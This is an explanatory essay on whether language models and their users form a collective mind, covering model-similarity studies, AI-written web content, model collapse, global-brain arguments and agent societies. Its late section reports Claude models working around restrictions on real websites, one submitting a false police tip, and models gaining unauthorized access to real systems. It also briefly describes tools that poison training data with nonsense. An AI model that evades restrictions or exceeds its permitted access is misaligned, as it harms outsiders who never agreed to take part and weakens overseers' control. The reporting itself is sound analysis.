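Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results and found the evidence weaker than it looked. Their main objection was to the measurement, as it was when some of them argued earlier that the sudden jumps in models' abilities mostly came from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions as a baseline. But any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time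 as a thief.

| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| To unrelated questions | Usually 0.1 to 0.2 |
| To the same question, with different ideas | Median of 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same question, from different models | Average of 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same question, from one model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

The figures come from overlapping but different sets of questions and models, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, a score of 0.71 evidently does not show that two models had the same idea. Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

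Another of the original measurements was also hard to interpret. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. If the models were completely interchangeable, the expected number would be

25 × (1 − C(1200, 50) / C(1250, 50)) ≈ 21.9,

because the fraction is the chance that 50 answers drawn at random from all 1,250 include none of a given model's 50. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

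Schaeffer and colleagues found one very common metaphor for time and many rare ones, so they did not find two groups either. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. When they asked for more original metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

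Neither study shows whether models are less varied than people. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service, but they suspected that language models had written most of them, so they left them out.

Shared mistakes are better evidence that the models have something in common, since the models can't have agreed simply because the answer was right. Kim and colleagues found that when models get the same question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance.

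### Does the web explain the similarity?

Shared training text is a likely cause of the similarity. Many builders start with the same web crawls and apply similar filters, so their models learn the same common phrases and some of the same errors. But Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the models may also have learned from one another's output, or that training on human preferences may have pushed them toward the same style.

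Common text and later training could easily work together. Suppose 40% of people's metaphors for time are rivers, and six other ideas have 10% each. Two people would both choose the river 16% of the time. Now suppose later training makes popular answers more dominant, in the same way as halving the temperature, which squares each probability. The river's share becomes

0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73%,

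and two separately trained models would both choose it 53% of the time. The numbers are made up, but they show how models could agree much more often than the people they learned from, without copying one another. To separate the causes, researchers could compare base models with their finished versions, or give the same later training to models that had learned from different text.

Whatever the cause, similar answers do not make the models one mind, just as nearly identical readings do not make two thermometers in the same room one instrument. Several models could form a larger system if they exchanged information and could affect each other's behavior. Differences between them would then be useful, and Farrell and colleagues suggest building societies of models with different perspectives that debate one another.

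"Hivemind" is a poor name for what Jiang and colleagues measured, because the 25 models did the same job and never communicated. Bees exchange signals and do different jobs, which lets a colony do things that no single bee can.

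## What happens when the models are put back on the network?

Language models are trained on web text and now write a substantial share of it, and agents built on them act on the web. Model-written text has not ruined later models so far, probably because developers still have the older human text. Models, users and networks together fit Vinge's later descriptions better than any model does alone. But there is little evidence that the combination is much more capable than its best parts, or that the people in it are guiding it.

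### How much of the web do models write?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl archives. It estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

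All such estimates depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and e the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, the detector will flag a share

f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

of all pages. The true share is therefore p = (f − e) / (s − e). Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and flags 22% overall. Then p is 0.20/0.78, or about 26%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the false alarms partly from pages saved before 2022, when models had written very little of the web.

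Other studies have measured AI-written text in different ways. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran one detector on English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to find newly published sites and tested the longest paragraph on each page. The marketing agency Graphite tested 55,400 English articles and listicles with three detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

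| Source | What it counted | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

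The AI share of new articles can hold steady while the share of all pages rises, because each month's new pages join a web that people wrote almost entirely by themselves until 2022. The gap between the first two rows is harder to explain. Both teams used Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate was even higher, at 33%, for English pages alone. Detector errors probably don't explain the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. If it also missed 20% of AI pages, Pew's corrected figure would be only about 11%. The two teams probably differed mainly in how much AI editing a page needed before they counted it.

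Even the highest of these figures is far below the 90% that Europol, the European Union's police agency, predicted in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). But the Pew Research Center notes that the samples probably include too few pages behind paywalls and logins.

AI text is most common on the web's least well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which includes small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. They found it on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard. Crawlers that visit well-linked sites first will therefore collect somewhat less of it. Quality filters may have the opposite effect, since Ai2 trained its filter for Olmo 3 partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text.

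Dolezal and colleagues also looked at how AI text was changing the content of the web. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, but the absolute difference was small, with very low similarity scores of 0.07 and 0.05. Pages with AI text also scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text each month and the rate of false statements, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed thought they were seeing more false statements. With only 33 months of data, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

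### What happens when models learn from models

A model trained on the web of 2026 learns partly from the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about this. It uses the term model collapse for the gradual loss of variety when each generation of models learns from the last one's output. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the output hardly varies.

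The simplest example involves no language. You draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and calculate their mean and their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. You then throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeat, so each round starts from the chance errors of the last.

One way to calculate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the sample's own mean and divide by 100. This gives a slightly low answer on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round, so after 100 rounds it is

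0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% of the original.

Shumailov and colleagues divided by 99, one less than the sample size, which removes the bias. The expected variance stays the same, but they proved that the actual variance still goes to zero if the process continues long enough. This is possible because a few runs with a much larger variance keep the average from falling while the variance shrinks in most runs. After 100 rounds, about three runs in four have a smaller variance than at the start, and a typical run keeps about 36% of it.

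With text, rare words and facts are the first to go. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has about a 37% chance of being absent from a new corpus of the same size drawn with the same word frequencies. Once it is absent, later rounds cannot bring it back. More common words last much longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that if a word originally occurred c times, the chance that it has vanished after k rounds is at most

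e^(−c/k).

A word that occurred 100 times has about a 0.005% chance of disappearing within 10 rounds and a 37% chance within 100. Complete collapse, in which only one word remains, takes far longer. In a similar simple model, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) shows that the expected number of rounds until complete collapse grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. Complete collapse is therefore almost irrelevant for a corpus of trillions of tokens, and losing rare knowledge is a more realistic concern.

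Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages from the articles, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the real articles less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with revival architecture, while a model five generations later wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round. Their way of generating text may have made the models degrade faster, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so left out unusual ones.

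### Why keeping the human text helps

The old web stays online when a new model comes out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of training a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, later models got worse and worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models' predictions stayed as good or improved. When the corpus grew but contained only model-written stories, later models still got worse, though more slowly.

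The researchers also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replace the old, each round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If all the data remain, the earlier data dilute the error from round i, and it counts only 1/i² as much. The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error, however many rounds follow.

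Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in the example with the normal distribution. If every round's numbers stay in the data, the expected variance levels off at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of the original, where n is the number drawn in each round. For n = 100, that is about 98%.

These results make a sudden collapse unlikely, but they are less reassuring about a slow decline. The language models had at most 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated even the "original" children's stories. In a similar test with images of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Kazdan and colleagues also kept all the data but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it, which may be closer to what a developer with a limited budget would do. The loss rose higher than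 in the runs that used all the data, then appeared to level off.

Later work adds conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping all the data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that when models learn from one another, the outcome depends on which sources feed which models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), several different models learning from their shared output did better over ten rounds than a single model learning from its own. The similarity of today's leading models is therefore a reason for some concern.

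Developers also test and choose the model-written text they train on, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, but most of these experiments omit that step. The leading models have kept improving as AI text has spread, so any harm has been smaller than the gains from better methods.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

A shortage of new human writing may be a bigger problem than an excess of AI writing. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that the models are smart because of what people put on the web without their help, and asked what would sustain the models if people stopped.

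Some people already withhold their writing by posting files to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that such restrictions spread quickly between 2023 and 2024. By the end, the restrictions fully applied to about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl, and to more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The requests do not remove copies that developers already have, so they mostly affect how well future models cover recent events and ideas.

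Site owners also lose readers when an AI system answers a question directly. In a Pew Research Center study of Americans' browsing in March 2025, Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page showed an AI summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. But a site that earns money from visitors has less reason to publish if fewer come.

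Some opponents of AI try to spoil the text used to train models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of pages filled with nonsense. Common Crawl had saved 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training corpus, and found one of those pages. FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among hundreds of millions will hardly affect a model, but deliberately faulty code got through more easily. A standard set of filters kept 93.6% of the code from another tool, although most of the samples the researchers checked had defects.

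In Vinge's example of USENET, people answered each other's questions and anyone in the group could read the answers. A question to a chatbot usually leaves no public answer for other people to read or for later models to train on.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

People increasingly depend on models to find and write the published text that the models themselves now depend on. Susan Schneider thinks this kind of interaction could produce a single larger system, and she sets out a four-premise argument in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024).

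| Premise | Schneider's view |
| --- | --- |
| 1. AI keeps improving until some systems are "hyperintelligent" | Already true |
| 2. One or more of these systems is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the Internet | Hard to tell, but likely within five to ten years |
| 3. People become nodes in it, both giving and receiving feedback | Already true |
| 4. If the first three hold, the connected people are part of a global brain | Links the others to the conclusion |

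She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain.

The first premise requires less of a system than Vinge's definition does. Schneider counts a system as hyperintelligent if it is either superintelligent or a "savant", far better than people at some things and much worse at others. When she made the argument, chatbots could already write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invented facts. A savant would not be superhuman under Vinge's 2010 definition, which requires surpassing people in every respect.

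The argument depends mostly on its second premise. For Schneider, a global brain has to be a complex adaptive system, like an economy or a flock of birds, whose parts adjust to one another and produce behavior that is hard to predict from the parts alone. It also draws on a large share of the Internet's content and has many of the abilities of a human brain. Such a system could pursue its own goals, or an organization could control it. Her example is Google's email, search, maps and other services, which share data and increasingly rely on general-purpose AI.

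Schneider thinks it is hard to know whether the second premise is true yet because a global brain could have hidden abilities. This makes the claim hard to test. By contrast, Kelly listed things to look for in the Internet's traffic, though his evidence was weak. Google's services clearly work together, but perhaps only because one company designed them well.

The third premise also depends on the second, because people can be nodes in a global brain only if one exists. Schneider's evidence supports a more modest claim, that people already exchange feedback with AI systems that might become a global brain. She considers brain implants and wearable computers, but thinks a phone and a social media account may be enough. A platform learns what holds a user's attention, shows more of it, and so changes what the user does next.

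The entity Schneider describes has people inside it, so it passes that test, but their role differs from the one in Vinge's examples. Players of the protein-folding game contributed their thinking, while social media users may contribute little more than their reactions. Schneider suggests that constant emotional material works against careful thought. She also notes that parts can lose freedom when they join a larger whole, as cells do in an animal's body. This is closer to the nightmare Vinge mentioned in 1993 than to his later hopes.

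Schneider herself is more worried than hopeful. She describes a "megasystem" control problem, in which AI services from competing companies interact and do things that none of the companies intended. Developers who test each service separately could miss this behavior.

### Wright's "brain of brains of brains"

The journalist Robert Wright draws a similar picture using the idea of the noosphere. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French paleontologist and priest, imagined the noosphere as a "brain of brains", with individual people as its neurons. In Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, Wright applied the same phrase to ChatGPT because its answers combine what many people have written. He suggested that its answer to a history question is roughly the one those writers would vote for.

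Wright adds another level in his 2026 book, *The God Test*. According to *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*, science writer Anil Ananthaswamy's review in Undark, Wright now thinks of each AI as a brain of brains, and of the noosphere with many AIs in it as a "brain of brains of brains".

Wright's picture includes both the people whose writing trained the models and the people who now use the models, talk to one another, and can notice mistakes and change direction. Vinge's scenario always depended on this second group, which a model by itself does not include.

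But Wright's account doesn't show that the larger system thinks better than its parts. Ananthaswamy praises Wright's sense of the big picture but finds it jarring when Wright moves from explaining how models work to crediting them with humanlike abilities. He thinks Wright's most contentious claim is that evolution might have a purpose, which an AI-rich noosphere would share. He also sees a tension in the book's advice, since Wright worries that people will hand over their thinking to AI but hopes that AI can help them understand one another, and asked Google's Gemini how it could do so.

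### Do people think better together with AI?

A group of people using AI could be more capable than the same group without it, or its members could all end up with the same ideas. *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes how both could happen. Models can help more people take part by translating and improving what they write, and can also suggest ideas or summarize a discussion. But they can also make people less willing to contribute to shared resources such as Wikipedia, create a false impression of agreement, and reduce the variety of views that makes a group useful.

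Experiments support parts of both accounts. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. On average, pairs with AI did barely better than individuals with AI, although they produced more of the very best ideas. AI also helped technical and commercial specialists propose more balanced solutions, which is part of what a colleague from another department normally does. The model therefore seems to have provided much of the benefit of a second person.

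Ideas can improve individually while becoming less varied overall. In Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people with this option as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative, but these stories were also more similar to one another. This helps the individual writer, but a group looking for something new may lose more than it gains, because it needs at least one person to try something different.

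Neither experiment shows what happens when large numbers of people use AI over years. A survey of scientists comes somewhat closer. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. These figures are self-reported, and the study came from Google, Google DeepMind and an MIT research group, so two of the three sell or develop AI. The backlog result seems more informative than the hours saved because it is less flattering to the technology. It suggests that AI speeds up producing ideas more than testing them.

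This evidence fits Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification better than it fits an awakened network. People with AI often do better than people without it. There is less evidence that a large group gains anything that one person with a good model would not.

### Agents without people

Agents can also interact with one another directly. The largest public example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site where more than two million registered agents can post, comment and vote in separate forums, much as people do on Reddit.

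In many respects the models behave like people online. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, along with some differences. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular forums, and enforced those norms on others. But *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the agents' network resembled human ones only in its overall proportions and was organized very differently inside.

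None of this is good evidence of a group mind. The models had learned from an enormous number of human discussions, including many on Reddit, so they were likely to produce similar ones on a site built like Reddit. The patterns are also only in how the agents talk, so they don't show whether the agents can solve a problem together that no single agent could solve alone.

It is unclear how much of the activity came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats the site as having no human participants, while *Structural Divergence* describes people and agents taking part together. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of API keys, which programs use like passwords. Wiz called the site a social network "any human can control". The paper also cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired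 Moltbook in March 2026.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. The agents might work together like employees of a company, or trade in a market where prices carry information that no single agent has.

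This is one of the closest modern proposals to a network waking up, except that it leaves out people. The intelligence would come from how the parts interact, and perhaps nobody would design the whole. The idea is plausible, since companies and markets already do things that no single person can. But a patchwork needs agents that differ in useful ways. Models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them may help much less than adding agents with different tools, information or training.

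In a patchwork of agents, people might own the agents and give them tasks, but the agents would do the thinking without people. A patchwork would therefore not be the scenario that Vinge in 2010 called "Computer Networks plus Humanity".

### Unintended actions on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live Internet access for all its internal evaluations.

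In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But according to Fortune, Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic had earlier disclosed more serious access by its models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's most powerful models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the Internet.

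The models in these incidents were working on tasks that people had given them, and an agent can treat a restriction as one more obstacle without any larger plan. The incidents are therefore no sign that the network has a will of its own. But they do show that a task set inside one company can affect people outside it, who never agreed to take part and may not know an agent is involved.

### Vinge's hope that people would guide the outcome

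Vinge hoped that people and their networks would become superhuman first and could then guide the other routes to superhuman intelligence. That order now looks unlikely. By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that no group of people had managed to prove, while groups of people using AI had shown much smaller gains.

People still guide the models. Site owners can refuse crawlers, users choose tasks and reject bad answers, and researchers look for harmful behavior. But the people with the most direct control work for a few developers. Most of the network's users can influence a model only slightly, by what they write, how they rate its answers, or whether they use it. This guidance is much weaker than what Vinge had in mind, because it gives users no way to decide anything together.

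Language models could help people make decisions together. Burton and colleagues think models could help large groups hold useful discussions, and Wright hopes AI can help people on opposite sides understand each other. Either use would be closer to Vinge's network scenario than a chatbot that answers one person at a time.

Vinge expected the group mind to help by finding more possibilities and remedies, but models already produce possibilities faster than many people can examine them, as the scientists' growing backlogs suggest. For now, guiding AI probably depends more on people's ability to check what models produce than on finding more possibilities. Checking can be slow, as when Anthropic needed two months to notice and report one false message to the police.
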